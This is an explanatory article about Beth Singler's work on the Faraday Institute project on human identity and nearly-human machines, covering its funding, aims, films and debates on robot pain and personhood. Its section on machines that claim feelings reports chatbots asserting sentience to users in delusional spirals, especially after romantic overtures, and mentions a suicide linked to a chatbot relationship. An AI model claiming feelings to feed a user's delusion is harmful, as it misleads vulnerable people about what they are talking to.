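# Beth Singler and the Faraday Institute project on human identity and nearly-human machines

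## The project, its people and its question

"Human Identity in an Age of Nearly-Human Machines" was a research project at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, England. From 2016 to 2018, a doctor, a computer scientist and an anthropologist on the project asked whether advances in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) would change what religious and secular people think a human being is. By "nearly-human machines" they meant robots and AI systems whose looks, behaviour or displays of emotion come close to those of people. The anthropologist, Beth Singler, made a series of short films for the project and studied how secular groups talk about AI in ways that resemble religion. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Zurich, where she works on digital religion.

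### The institute and the grant

The Faraday Institute studies how science and religion relate to each other. According to its *In memoriam Dr Jack Templeton*, the first grant that helped launch it in January 2006 came from the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds work on such questions. The institute belonged to St Edmund's College, Cambridge, until the end of September 2018, when it became an independent charity. At that time, the college announced that the institute's research would focus mainly on science and the Christian faith. In *Academic Research*, the institute says it has a "Christian ethos" and is open to a wide diversity of opinions.

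The project's aims refer to "religious" understandings in general, but the religious responses offered at the team's weekend course in September 2016 were all Christian. Singler noted this in *Reality Robots and Religion or of Christians and Computer Scientists* (2016), two days after the course ended. She added "at this point", so she presumably expected the range to widen.

The money came from a sister charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Its grant number 0103 funded "The Science of Human Flourishing", a programme that included the project. Robert White, a geophysicist and co-founder of the institute, directed the programme. The grant was for $5,813,304 and ran from 1 April 2015 to 30 September 2018, according to the foundation's *The Science of Human Flourishing*. It covered six research sub-projects and a programme of public outreach. The other sub-projects dealt with the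 structure of the physical world, mystical experience, character formation in adversity, ancient scriptures and purpose in biology.

It is unclear how much of the programme's $5.8 million grant went to the work on nearly-human machines. Neither the foundation's grant page nor the list of grants in the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Research* has a separate figure, and the latter lists the whole programme at £3 million. An even split six ways would come to a little under $1 million before subtracting any spending on outreach, but there is no particular reason to think the split was even. The $5.8 million figure overstates the budget for the study of robots, probably by a lot. The Faraday Institute's *The Science of Human Flourishing* (2020), the closing summary for the whole programme, accordingly has only a few sentences on AI.

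### Who did what

John Wyatt and Peter Robinson led the Faraday Institute's project *Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines*. Singler was the research associate from February 2016 to October 2018, her first post after her doctorate. She made the films and blogged about the work as it went along.

Wyatt, a doctor, spent more than 25 years looking after newborn babies in intensive care and did research on preventing brain damage in them. In the Faraday Institute's *Prof John Wyatt* he writes that clinical work drew him into disputes about the nature of humanity at the beginning and end of life. He was co-principal investigator, responsible for supervising junior researchers, and he gave the opening talk of the 2016 course, on AI, robots and human identity. Wyatt and Williams later collected Christian responses to AI from a number of contributors in *The Robot Will See You Now* (2021).

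Robinson, professor of computer technology at Cambridge, had been building some of the machines in question. His group works on inferring people's mental states from their faces, voices, posture and gestures, and on making robots and cartoon avatars express emotion, according to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Peter Robinson*. One early system, which he built with Rana el Kaliouby in the mid-2000s, recognised complex emotions that unfold over several seconds of video. They trained it on clips of professional actors and tested it on emotions acted out by conference delegates. He spoke at the 2016 course on the ethics of emotionally responsive machines.

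Singler's field was new religious movements, the scholarly term for recent and mostly small religions. She took all three of her degrees in theology and religious studies at Cambridge, writing her undergraduate thesis on modern Pagan witchcraft and her master's thesis on Pro-Ana, an online movement that embraces anorexia. Her doctorate was on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea in which believers use the language of evolution and spirituality to describe certain children, and some adults, as a new kind of person. Between her first degree and her master's, she spent eight years in London as a freelance script editor and temp, which partly explains why she, an anthropologist, later made films.

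Singler's earlier work on Indigo Children has more in common with her work on AI than it seems to. In an interview that the Faraday Institute published in late 2016, she said that the people she had studied were religious innovators with a strong interest in science and technology, even if others might call their version of it pseudoscience. They gathered mostly online, where she also found people reacting to AI. She saw the job advertised while at a conference and, as a self-declared "huge geek", already knew the science fiction. She described both of her senior colleagues as having a faith background and long-standing ties to the institute. As far as she knew, she was the only social anthropologist at the September course.

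### The aims, taken apart

Wyatt, Singler and Robinson set out the project's aims in *Human identity in an age of machines*. They argued that machines are coming to resemble humans in appearance, movement and simulated empathy. This may be a "genuine convergence" of human and machine abilities, or it may only look like one. If it is genuine, it may fundamentally change common social and religious ideas of what it means to be human.

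The team started from the strong premise that humanoid robots were becoming "virtually indistinguishable from human beings" in looks, movement and responsiveness. They did not plan to measure this resemblance, although it can be measured. An experimenter could show people a robot and a human, vary the distance and length of the encounter, and count how often people mistook one for the other. For empathy, people could rate comforting replies without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.

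That was too strong a claim for the machines of 2016 to 2018. The biggest event of the period came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat an international champion at the board game Go. A roundtable that the Religious Studies Project held with the Faraday Institute took that match as its starting point. But AlphaGo had no face or voice and could not hold a conversation. The same year brought *Sunspring*, a short film scripted by a program trained on hundreds of science fiction screenplays. In *Short Course* (2016), Singler thought that no viewer would take it for human work, because the dialogue was disjointed, any plot was obscure, and the characters kept asking what was going on. Even Robinson's own robot head, Charles, which copied people's facial expressions in 2018, fell short. According to Scroll.in's *Charles is (probably) the mind-reading, human-mimicking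 robot everyone warned us about*, Robinson admitted that the expressions looked strange because the motors and control programs were not fine enough to reproduce a human face.

Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent language, came into wide use some years later, from late 2022. Singler's first paper on them dates from 2024. So in the project, a nearly-human machine mainly meant a humanoid robot, whereas most people would encounter human-like machines through typed conversation. The other half of the premise, that AI would simulate compassion and empathy more and more realistically, has proved much more accurate.

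It is harder to tell whether a convergence is genuine, partly because the team did not say what "genuine" meant. If it refers only to abilities and behaviour, as their wording suggests, one needs to test the machine's performance broadly, in situations nobody has prepared it for. If it means that the machine understands or feels something, behaviour alone is not enough evidence, and one needs a theory of which physical systems have minds. The team also called a machine's empathy a "simulation", which already implies that it is not real. An anthropologist has little to contribute on whether a robot feels. Singler said as much in the 2016 interview, where she expected that we might never be able to prove it either way.

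Her discipline can help study changes in people's ideas of being human. Showing that machines caused such a change would require knowing what people thought before and what they think later, and having some reason to attribute the difference to machines rather than, say, falling church attendance or new findings about animal minds. Surveys repeated over a decade or more would be the obvious tool. Ethnography, which means long and close observation of a group, can add what surveys miss about how people reason when a machine unsettles a distinction they had relied on, and which older stories they turn to.

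People's ideas of the human can change in response to machines that merely seem human, so the third claim in the aims does not depend on the second, although the aims present the change as conditional on the convergence being genuine. The hypothesis in the formal proposal, which is part of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Human identity in an age of machines*, is better on this point. The team proposed to test whether technical advances, together with more frequent and more intense dealings with intelligent machines, were changing popular and scholarly understandings of human identity. An anthropologist can study that without first settling whether the machines have inner lives.

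The proposal also broke the subject into five research questions, and they vary a good deal in kind:

- how advances in AI affect popular ideas of human nature, as films and novels express them
- what they mean for religious beliefs in human uniqueness, in particular the Jewish and Christian teaching that human beings are "in the image of God"
- whether a successful simulation of human behaviour tells us anything new about ourselves, or strengthens a materialist view of persons
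- what follows for human relationships, and for the care of children and of disabled and elderly people, if robots come to serve as companions
- how, if at all, governments should regulate human-like robots

Fieldwork suits the question about popular ideas. It can also show how believers understand the image of God, but not how they should. The question about materialism is philosophical. The question about care is partly empirical, but studying it properly would have required time in nurseries and care homes that use robots, which the proposal does not include.

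The team planned small group discussions and semi-structured interviews (conversations around prepared topics that can also move beyond them) with specialists in computing, philosophy, theology, neuroscience, the social sciences and regulation. These are sensible ways to learn how scholars think, but they cannot show that popular ideas are changing, because they involve specialists rather than the public and have no earlier measurement to compare with. The proposal describes the "fundamental aim" as promoting a conversation between disciplines, and Singler, in *Ch ch changes* (2016), likewise called bringing experts together a core element. The design was fine for that purpose but weak as a test of the hypothesis.

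### How Singler worked

In her curriculum vitae, Singler describes her research for the project as ethnographic fieldwork among AI technologists and experts, together with a survey of technological and pop-cultural sources on AI. She also used digital ethnography, which means studying a group by observing, and sometimes joining, its life online. In late 2016 she spent much of her time on social media, following conversations about AI as they happened and trying to take part in some of them. Her 2019 paper, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, draws on fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and among groups preoccupied with superintelligent AI. Her first paper from the project, which she announced in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), was about a thought experiment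 from an online forum.

At a 2016 conference at Jesus College, Cambridge, participants were mapping machines on two scales, one for consciousness and one for "humanlikeness". A brick would sit near the bottom of both, and Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, much higher. Singler objected that humanlikeness is something people ascribe to a machine rather than an objective quality it has. AlphaGo would score barely above a brick because its only human trait was playing a game, yet fans had drawn it as a young boy or girl in the style of Japanese animation, sometimes with mechanical hands or animal ears. She wanted researchers to take account of this anthropomorphism and to look for it outside the laboratory.

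The point about ascription seems right, and it makes resemblance something an anthropologist can study after all. But the drawings are weak evidence for it. Artists in the same tradition also draw battleships and whole countries as girls and boys, and nobody infers that they find battleships humanlike. She also cited protests from people who saw videos of engineers knocking robots over. These are better evidence, because at least some of those people seem to have minded.

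Her sources also had limits. The Jesus College meeting ran under Chatham House rules, so she could report what people had said but not who had said it, and readers cannot tell whether a remark came from a leading AI researcher or a financier. People often asked her how she could believe what strangers told her online, especially about their religion. She answered that we also take names, feelings and beliefs on trust face to face. That is a fair reply to the worry about lying, but people who post about superintelligence are still a small and unusual part of the public whose ideas the project hoped to track. Similarly, the survey of films and novels can show which images of AI were circulating, but learning what viewers and readers took from them requires asking those people.

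## Robot pain and the question of personhood

Singler's short film *Pain in the Machine* (2016), which she made with the pharmacologist Ewan St John Smith, opens with a woman who loses patience with her Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and kicks it down the stairs. The film then covers how pain works in people, whether a machine could have anything like it, and whether anyone should build a machine that does.

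Pain is partly a protective signal. The University of Cambridge's *Pain in the machine*, a web page about the film, gives the example of a finger in a flame. A signal travels up the nervous system, and the brain makes the person pull the finger away. Some machines already do something comparable, such as cars that detect and avoid obstacles and lift doors that do not shut on people's fingers. But this falls short of pain, because pain is also an emotion. Motherboard's *Why Robots Need to Feel Pain* quotes Cambridge neuroscientist Ben Seymour, who says in the film that some people consider pain "the pinnacle of consciousness".

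Marta Halina, a Cambridge philosopher of cognitive science, makes the film's case that robots could feel pain. She argues that humans seem to be no different from very complex machines made of biological material, so machines as complex as humans might have the same abilities, including the ability to feel pain. This supports the possibility of robot pain, provided the biological material isn't essential, but it doesn't help identify which machines would feel pain. Most people think a mouse feels pain even though it is much simpler than a person, and few people worry about hurting a national power grid, despite its enormous complexity.

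Whether anyone should build such a robot depends largely on whether the protective half of pain works without the emotional half. If it does, engineers can give a robot the reflex without the suffering, and there is little left to debate. If it does not, they have to weigh making the robot safer against making it suffer. Singler left this open. There is some evidence that the halves can separate in people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report being in pain but are indifferent to it. Still, minding pain may itself help protect people, since someone who does not mind a burn has less reason to avoid the next one.

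The film also moves between three questions that can have different answers: whether a machine feels pain, whether people believe it does, and how they ought to treat it. The university's web page describes viewers who pitied a kicked robot, then remarks that pain is "both felt and perceived", and ends with the prediction that emotionally literate robots will "surely" have rights. The viewers' pity is evidence about the viewers, but it does not show that the robot felt anything. Whether the robot has rights is a separate question.

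In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate a selection of 26 things, from a plate to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. For the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, the Roomba averaged 4.86, the lowest of the 14 AI systems and barely above the plate's 3.64. Yet it averaged 18.41 on questions about how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves. So people can give a thing some moral weight while thinking it feels almost nothing. The Roomba's moral score may only reflect that it belongs to somebody, since the score was not significantly different from a hard drive's.

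### What people infer about machines

Singler's doubt that anyone could prove whether a machine feels something "identical to humans" went with two further claims in the 2016 interview with the Faraday Institute:

- People will infer pain anyway, especially if a machine comes up to them and says "I feel pain".
- These inferences will shape people's relationships with machines, including machines that feel nothing.

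She again cited people's distress at videos of engineers knocking robots over, in this case prototypes from the robotics company Boston Dynamics. She said that nothing in those robots' systems could even remotely count as pain.

That example is hard to reconcile with her claim about proof. If Singler could be confident that those robots felt nothing, then knowing how a machine works settles at least the easy cases. "Identical" is also too strict a standard, since nobody can prove that two people feel the same thing when they burn their fingers. She is probably right that proof is unattainable for complicated machines, but there can still be evidence. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), her later paper with Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, gives a good example. It notes that the commercial language models of early 2024 did no computing between replies.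 If such a model produced the sentence "I often think about human history", it could not be referring to continuous thinking in the background.

The claim that people infer pain in robots is better supported for vivid moments than for considered judgments. In a survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants' ratings of the capacity for pain and pleasure did not differ significantly between Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and the Roomba. They rated ChatGPT level with a rock. The highest-rated AI, a robot puppy called Jennie, averaged 16.87, far below an ant. But these participants saw neutral pictures and two-sentence descriptions, not footage of an engineer kicking Spot. Someone can wince at that footage and say afterwards that the robot felt nothing, much as people cry over characters in films.

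Pauketat and colleagues tested something close to the claim about relationships. In one experiment, 256 US adults read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. Some read that it had moods and had taken intense pleasure in a cool breeze, while the others read that it felt nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated Corion's sentience at about 69 on average, and the second at about 6. Some of that gap must come from people repeating what they had just read. The first group agreed only slightly more that fairness applies to AIs, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups' views on how people should treat AIs differed by a similar amount, but that difference just missed statistical significance.

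These questions were about robots and AIs in general, so concern for Corion itself may have risen more. The first group also saw AI as more harmful and gave more support to bans on advanced AI. In the survey of 14 real systems by Ladak and colleagues, the systems that people rated as more able to feel tended to get more moral concern. So Singler seems right that such inferences matter, but they can lead to wariness as well as kindness.

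### When a machine says that it feels

Most of the later evidence on Singler's "I feel pain" prediction concerns consciousness and emotions in general rather than pain. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites recent surveys in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes one of the same surveys more cautiously, as showing that most people were willing to grant *some possibility* of consciousness. Ladak and colleagues cite another US survey, in which only 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient. These results are consistent if many people will not rule out that ChatGPT is conscious but few firmly believe it.

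People may mean different things when they call a chatbot conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the same words, including pretence, giving the answer a survey seems to expect, loyalty to an online community, imaginative play, ordinary belief and delusion. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, markets it as an "empathetic friend" but says on a help page that it is not sentient. A user who calls Replika caring may be playing along in much the same way.

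Chat logs give more direct evidence of how people behave with a machine that talks about its feelings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers people whose conversations with chatbots had come to involve delusions. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or be sentient. This is consistent with Singler's prediction. But a sample like this cannot show how often such claims persuade people in general, and the users also influenced the chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. To isolate the effect of the words "I feel pain", a researcher would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same conversation, with the claim in only one group's version.

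Shanahan and Singler studied how such talk comes about by analysing two conversations that Shanahan had in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic. In the first, which ran to 43,000 words over two days, he began by "whispering" a request for a story about the model's situation, and then asked about its consciousness. The reply expressed uncertainty but mentioned sensations that "could perhaps be compared to emotions". Shanahan kept supplying themes and urging the model to be more adventurous, and it followed his lead. He and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness. They also note that some developers have trained their models to deny being conscious, while others have allowed more open discussion. A machine's statement that it feels pain therefore depends heavily on its developer's choices and its user's prompts,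 which makes it poor evidence of pain even if people find it convincing.

They report that such conversations can produce a compelling feeling of connection with a fellow conscious being, even in people who know in detail how the systems work. They expect a stronger effect in people who don't. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and an expert who spends two days coaxing a model may well be more absorbed than someone asking it for a recipe.

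Singler's method here is to "bracket off" whether claims are true, as ethnographers do when studying religious believers, and to study where the ideas come from. The two authors write that what matters is "not ontological validity, but potential impact" on individuals and society. This is close to her position in 2016, and it suits research into what people believe. I would be less comfortable using it to decide how to treat a machine, because if the machine can suffer, the impact on the machine matters too.

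### People as machines, machines as objects

In 2016 Singler was concerned that people might go on treating robots as objects even after the robots had reached human-level intelligence. This objectification worried her more than anthropomorphism, which did not concern her much. In the interview with the Faraday Institute, she asked what such treatment would imply about humanity. She compared it to the way people often still mistreat animals even as research finds more intelligence in them, and to Western civilisation's poor treatment of cultures it presumed to be less intelligent.

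Singler's comparisons show that people have underrated other minds before, often when it suited them, but the comparisons fit machines imperfectly. Colonisers ignored good evidence, since colonised peoples were plainly human and could speak for themselves, whereas the evidence about machines is in doubt. The comparison with animals is closer, but it suggests that feeling matters more than intelligence. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, however clever the dog is, and a robot could match human intelligence without feeling anything.

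She also seems to have underrated the harm anthropomorphism can do. Ladak and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after developing a close relationship with a chatbot he perceived as sentient. This kind of harm does not require a machine with human-level intelligence, whereas she called her worry about objectification hypothetical.

Singler uses the word "robomorphism" for responding to humans as if they were machines, the reverse of anthropomorphism. Her example in a 2017 article from the University of Cambridge was Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which aims to link the human brain to a computer. Musk says computers will become so sophisticated that people will need brain implants, or "neural laces", to keep up. This reasoning is robomorphic because it treats people as processors that have fallen behind and need an upgrade. Giving someone an implant does not in itself treat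 them as a machine, and few people would say that fitting a pacemaker does.

Halina's remark that humans seem no different from very complex machines would presumably count as robomorphism too, and the film's case for robot pain depends on it. Naming the habit does not show that it is a mistake, but Wyatt (2018) tried to show that it is in *Could a robot ever have real human identity?*, a lecture at the Faraday summer course. He accepted that doctors and psychologists may usefully think of the brain as a computer, or of people as "hard-wired" to like music, but insisted that these are metaphors and not descriptions.

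### Could a robot be a person?

In its closing summary for the whole programme, the Faraday Institute was much more definite than Singler, writing that AI may mimic many human responses, "but it lacks creativity and personhood". It cited no study or other evidence for this and did not define either word.

If creativity means producing something new and worthwhile, people can test for it, and the answer will differ between systems and change over time. Programs that write stories and make images to order have since made the claim hard to defend in that form. Personhood raises a different problem. If it consists of certain abilities, the institute needed to name them and show that AI lacked them, but if it is a status that no ability can confer, research on robots could not have shown that AI lacked it. The AI of 2020 probably lacked personhood on almost any definition, but the summary reads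 as a statement of belief among the conclusions of a research programme, and it is closer to Wyatt's view than to Singler's.

According to the Faraday Institute's account of his lecture, Wyatt holds that personhood is foundational and that matter and energy cannot fully explain it. In his view, human persons give and receive love freely, as the persons of the Christian Trinity do. He also drew on the Nicene Creed, an early statement of Christian belief, which describes the Son as "begotten, not made". Children likewise share their parents' nature but have their own personalities, he argued, whereas a machine is a product of human will and is ours to mould and control. In *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*, Wyatt (2020) added that compassion depends on shared experience, and that a machine cannot know what it means to suffer or to fear death.

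The theological parts will mostly persuade people who already accept the theology. The argument from shared experience doesn't require the theology, but it depends on the assumption that a machine cannot suffer, which is the point in dispute. If people could mould and control a being that felt something, their control would be a reason to worry about how they treated it.

Wyatt still favours some limits on how people treat robots. He asks whether the law should permit violence against humanoid robots that plead realistically for mercy, and he favours regulating sex robots because acting out abuse could harm the people who do it. He is also more worried than Singler about deception, because a chatbot, unlike a dog, can talk back, and its speech seems to reveal a mind. One remedy he discusses is the "Turing Red Flag", a proposal by the computer scientist Toby Walsh to require designs that prevent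 people from mistaking a machine for a human.

In *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?* (2023), Michael Reiss, a professor of science education at University College London, asks what would have to be true for no robot ever to be a person. He defines a person, roughly, as something with a non-trivial degree of self-awareness and at least some rationality and moral awareness. A separate grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded his work, so it was not an output of the project.

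Reiss objects to excluding robots by restricting personhood to our own species, because intelligent aliens could use the same reasoning to deny that we are persons. He is unsure that persons must be carbon-based, and notes that engineers are already working on robots that use animal muscle and on xenobots, tiny entities made from frog cells. He also finds no sharp biological line between persons and non-persons, since persons evolved from non-persons and each of us developed from a single cell. He has less of an answer to the belief that God set humans apart, observing only that interpretations of "the image of God" have varied. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that some robots will one day be persons.

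His argument weakens several common reasons for thinking robots can't be persons, but it does not show that engineers will succeed in building one. Evolution produced persons through living bodies, and it is unclear how much of that process engineers can skip. He also appeals to history, including the 1929 ruling that women were "persons" under Canada's constitution, but that ruling corrected a mistake about people who had been persons all along.

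Reiss and Wyatt fundamentally disagree over whether personhood is a set of abilities. If it is, Reiss's conclusion is at least reasonable, but newborn babies may not qualify as persons, as he acknowledges. Wyatt, who spent his career treating newborns, would presumably find that unacceptable. His own view counts newborns as persons, but it also means that no ability a robot acquired could make it a person.

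Reiss agrees with Singler on one point, that people will see more and more robots as persons, whatever philosophers and theologians decide. He retells the story of a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot.

### Electronic persons

A legal person does not need a mind. Companies can own property and owe damages without anyone having to show that they feel anything. This is relevant to what the University of Cambridge article describes as an "EU proposal for rights for electronic persons", which Singler mentioned in 2017 as one possible legal framework for AI.

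The proposal to make some robots "electronic persons" was mainly about liability. In a resolution of 16 February, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament did not base this status on pain or consciousness, and it specified that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

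AI experts from several member states objected on legal and ethical grounds in an open letter to the Commission, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* reports that the Commission's own expert group then judged legal personality for robots unnecessary. In October 2020 the Parliament passed three resolutions on AI, none of which gave AI systems legal personality. The one on intellectual property explicitly rejected it, according to CAIDP's *European Parliament adopts resolutions on AI*. LSTS (2020), a research group in Brussels, announced a blog post in which the law professors Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert argued that the Parliament was wrong.

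## The four films and other public work

*Pain in the Machine* was the first of four short documentaries in which Singler put the project's questions to the public. The second is about companion robots, the third about making machines behave well and the fourth about machine consciousness. Judging by their published descriptions, none is mainly about religion, although Singler notes in her curriculum vitae that the series included interviews with theologians as well as philosophers. None of the films was devoted to the project's question about the "image of God".

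### How the first film came about

Cambridge Shorts, a scheme funded by the Wellcome Trust and the University of Cambridge, helped early-career researchers make professional short films with local filmmakers. The organisers wanted to pair biomedical researchers with people from the arts, humanities and social sciences, so they held what the university calls "a kind of speed dating event". There Singler met Ewan St John Smith, who runs a research group on pain and the sensory nerves. At a second event they met Colin Ramsay and James Uren of Little Dragon Films. The scheme gave £4,000 for the film in April 2016.

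The pairing probably explains the subject, since pain was Smith's speciality. None of the project's five research questions mentions pain, but it turned out to be a good fit.

The University of Cambridge released the 12-minute film on 31 October 2016, and Motherboard covered it the same week. Singler (2016) wanted it to be very accessible and "perhaps even a little humorous", and she reported 6,337 views on YouTube after ten days. The count was nearly 12,000 by the time of her interview with the Faraday Institute later that year.

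In November 2017 the film won Best Research Film of the Year from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder. Singler and the filmmakers received the award at BAFTA, the British film academy, according to Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films wins 'Best Research Film of the Year'*. The award came with £2,000 towards the next film.

Most of the production money for the prize-winning film seems to have come from outside the project, which mainly contributed Singler's time. After good feedback on the first film, the Faraday Institute helped pay for the other three. In *Rise of the Machines*, Singler lists three further funders for the series: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, a Cambridge research centre), the Economic and Social Research Council, and the chip designer Arm. She does not say how much each gave.

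### Companions, good machines and consciousness

In *Friend in the Machine* (2017), Singler asks whether a robot can be a true friend and whether people are lonely enough to consider relationships with machines. The Cambridge Festival of Ideas and the Cambridge Film Festival showed the film in October 2017, and the Faraday Institute's page for it is dated 21 November. Publicity from Cambridge Network, a local business association, also raises the practical concern that the population is ageing rapidly and there are fewer resources to care for people.

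A robot could ease loneliness without being a friend, as the radio does for some people. Deciding that robots cannot be friends therefore would not settle whether a care home should buy one. To decide that, one would want to know whether residents feel better and whether the home then cuts the hours that human carers spend with them.

The film also considers robots that help children with autism to communicate, according to the *Friend In The Machine* page on the video site Kidibot. One of the speakers is Jem Davies, who was then in charge of machine learning at Arm. Arm helped fund the series and could expect to profit if companion robots became popular, so Davies is not a disinterested source on whether people need them, though he may still be right. The page is open about Arm's involvement.

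The third film, *Good in the Machine*, came out in July 2018. In it, Singler (2018) asks how people can make "good" AI, what it means for a machine to be ethical, and how people can use AI ethically. The speakers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about superintelligent AI; Sandra Wachter, who works on law and AI; and Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge. Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films proudly presents third documentary film about AI* announced a screening on 18 July, followed by a panel with CFI director Stephen Cave and two younger researchers on AI policy and law.

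Much of this film is about value alignment, which means getting a machine to act on good values. The publicity refers to instilling "our shared human values", but even if engineers learned to make a machine pursue whatever values they chose, people would still disagree about which ones to choose. Using AI ethically is another problem, since a machine that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants something bad.

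The last film, *Ghost in the Machine*, appeared on 28 March 2019, about five months after Singler joined Homerton College, Cambridge, and after the project's grant had ended. In it, Singler (2019) asks what consciousness is, whether AI could ever have it, whether anyone could prove that it did, and what would follow for society. In 2017 she had planned a film on "consciousness and personhood", but the published description mentions only consciousness. The Faraday Institute does not list the interviewees. The film is unrelated to Valerie Veatch's feature-length documentary *The Ghost in the Machine*, which, according to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*, traces AI back to eugenics.

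### Science fiction in the films

The first film mixes interviews with clips from popular culture, which give viewers a familiar starting point. In one clip, from *The Simpsons*, a burning android asks why it was programmed to feel pain. Singler told the University of Cambridge in 2017 that science fiction often gives a wide audience its first encounter with a possible technology, and that it can encourage engineers to build it.

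She also complained that, because stories need conflict, science fiction about machines tends to offer either utopia or dystopia and to leave out "the complexities in the middle".

She is right about the need for conflict. Isaac Asimov's robot stories depend on three laws meant to keep robots safe, and if the laws worked perfectly there would be no story, according to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. But the stories don't fit the rest of her complaint, because they are mostly about sensible-looking rules with unintended consequences. That subject is neither utopian nor dystopian, and it is fairly close to the subject of *Good in the Machine*. The *Simpsons* scene doesn't fit either category very well. The complaint applies better to the few images that newspapers reuse than to science fiction as a whole.

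In later interviews and articles, Singler put more of the blame on the press. In MediaCat's *AI and The Human Narrative*, she objects to newspapers that illustrate quite banal advances with pictures of the Terminator. She also suggests that people's assumption that anything like us would turn on us may reflect what we think of ourselves. In an article for the UK Science Park Association, written while she was at Homerton, she says she is increasingly concerned about the blurring of fact and fiction.

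The films run some of the same risk, because a viewer who half-remembers one a year later may remember the clip better than the neuroscientist. Singler could reply, probably correctly, that a documentary without clips would have had fewer viewers.

### Festivals and schools

Singler gave a talk based on *Pain in the Machine* in May 2017 at the Hay Festival, a large literary festival in Wales, which had named her one of 30 thinkers to watch to mark its thirtieth year. In the University of Cambridge's article about the talk, she said that AI may take over mental jobs that people still want to do as well as physical jobs they don't, and that people who have long defined themselves by what they do may have to ask "what humans are actually for". She thought it unlikely that anyone would stop making robots. She did not think there were definitive answers, but wanted people to have places to learn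 what was happening and talk about it.

Her curriculum vitae lists talks to public, government and industry audiences during the project years. In 2017 she took part in a Cambridge debate on whether AI and robotics will make us happier, spoke at the Science Museum in London on how to make a robot, and addressed a Foreign Office workshop in Berlin on the stories people tell about AI. In 2018 she joined a panel at the Edinburgh Science Festival on what robots think about when no one is around, and the Cheltenham Science Festival hosted a screening and panel for *Pain in the Machine*. She also spoke at Amazon's Cambridge research office and at Google DeepMind.

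Most of these audiences had chosen to spend an hour or more on AI. The makers of *Good in the Machine* said it was for "a tech-savvy general public". School pupils, by contrast, mostly watch what the teacher puts on. Singler had been showing *Pain in the Machine* in schools by the spring of 2017, although the university does not say how many. A teaching resource for *Good in the Machine* later appeared on Australia Science TV's page for the film. The page lists the film under ecosystems, the body and energy, among other topics, so a teacher looking for something on ethics might not find it.

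### The House of Lords

On 16 November 2017 six members of a House of Lords committee on AI visited Cambridge, where they went to Microsoft Research, two start-ups and then CFI. Singler and two other researchers from CFI's project on stories about AI spoke to them. Sarah Dillon said the real danger was incompetent or poorly aligned systems rather than malevolent ones, Kanta Dihal discussed Asimov's laws, and Singler described her films.

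*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, describes her contribution in two sentences of an appendix about the visit. It says that she made the films to provoke debate and that a survey with each film produced quantitative data about public opinion, but it gives none of the data. It names *Pain*, *Good* and *Ghost* but omits *Friend*, which had already been shown at two festivals, while *Good* and *Ghost* were still months away. The note-taker probably confused finished films with planned ones.

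Singler's curriculum vitae says that she "gave evidence" to the committee and that the final report cites her research and films. This is loosely true. The committee mentions the films, but it does not list her as a witness or name her in its chapter on public understanding of AI.

That chapter opens with a point much like hers, that popular culture's picture of AI is "light-years away" from a more complex and mundane reality. But many AI researchers told the committee that Hollywood and the press had given people too negative a view, so the members could have got the idea from them. CFI also submitted written evidence in December 2017, which may have brought some of Singler's thinking to the committee. It is hard to identify any conclusion that would have been different without her.

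The chapter also contains some evidence against the idea that stories govern what people think. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, told the committee that people in its study of attitudes to machine learning had been broadly pragmatic, wanting to know who would use a system, who would benefit and whether it was necessary. Only 9% of people in a related survey had heard the term "machine learning", so images like the Terminator could still shape many people's first impressions. But once people consider a specific use, they seem to judge it largely on its merits. If so, films about particular uses, such as *Friend in the Machine*, may do more good than arguments about the genre.

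### Did the films change anyone's mind?

Singler invited viewers of the first film to take a survey, linked under the video, with questions about who they were and whether they had learned anything. In her blog post *Friend in the Machine* (Singler, 2018), she invited viewers of the second film to do the same. None of the publications on her curriculum vitae appears to report the results.

Even with results, a survey like this would be weak evidence. Respondents have finished the film and cared enough to click a link, so they are likely to be its keenest viewers. They can say that they learned something, but nobody asked them beforehand what they knew. The committee's description of the surveys as data on public opinion is also too generous, since the respondents had just watched a film about the subject of the questions.

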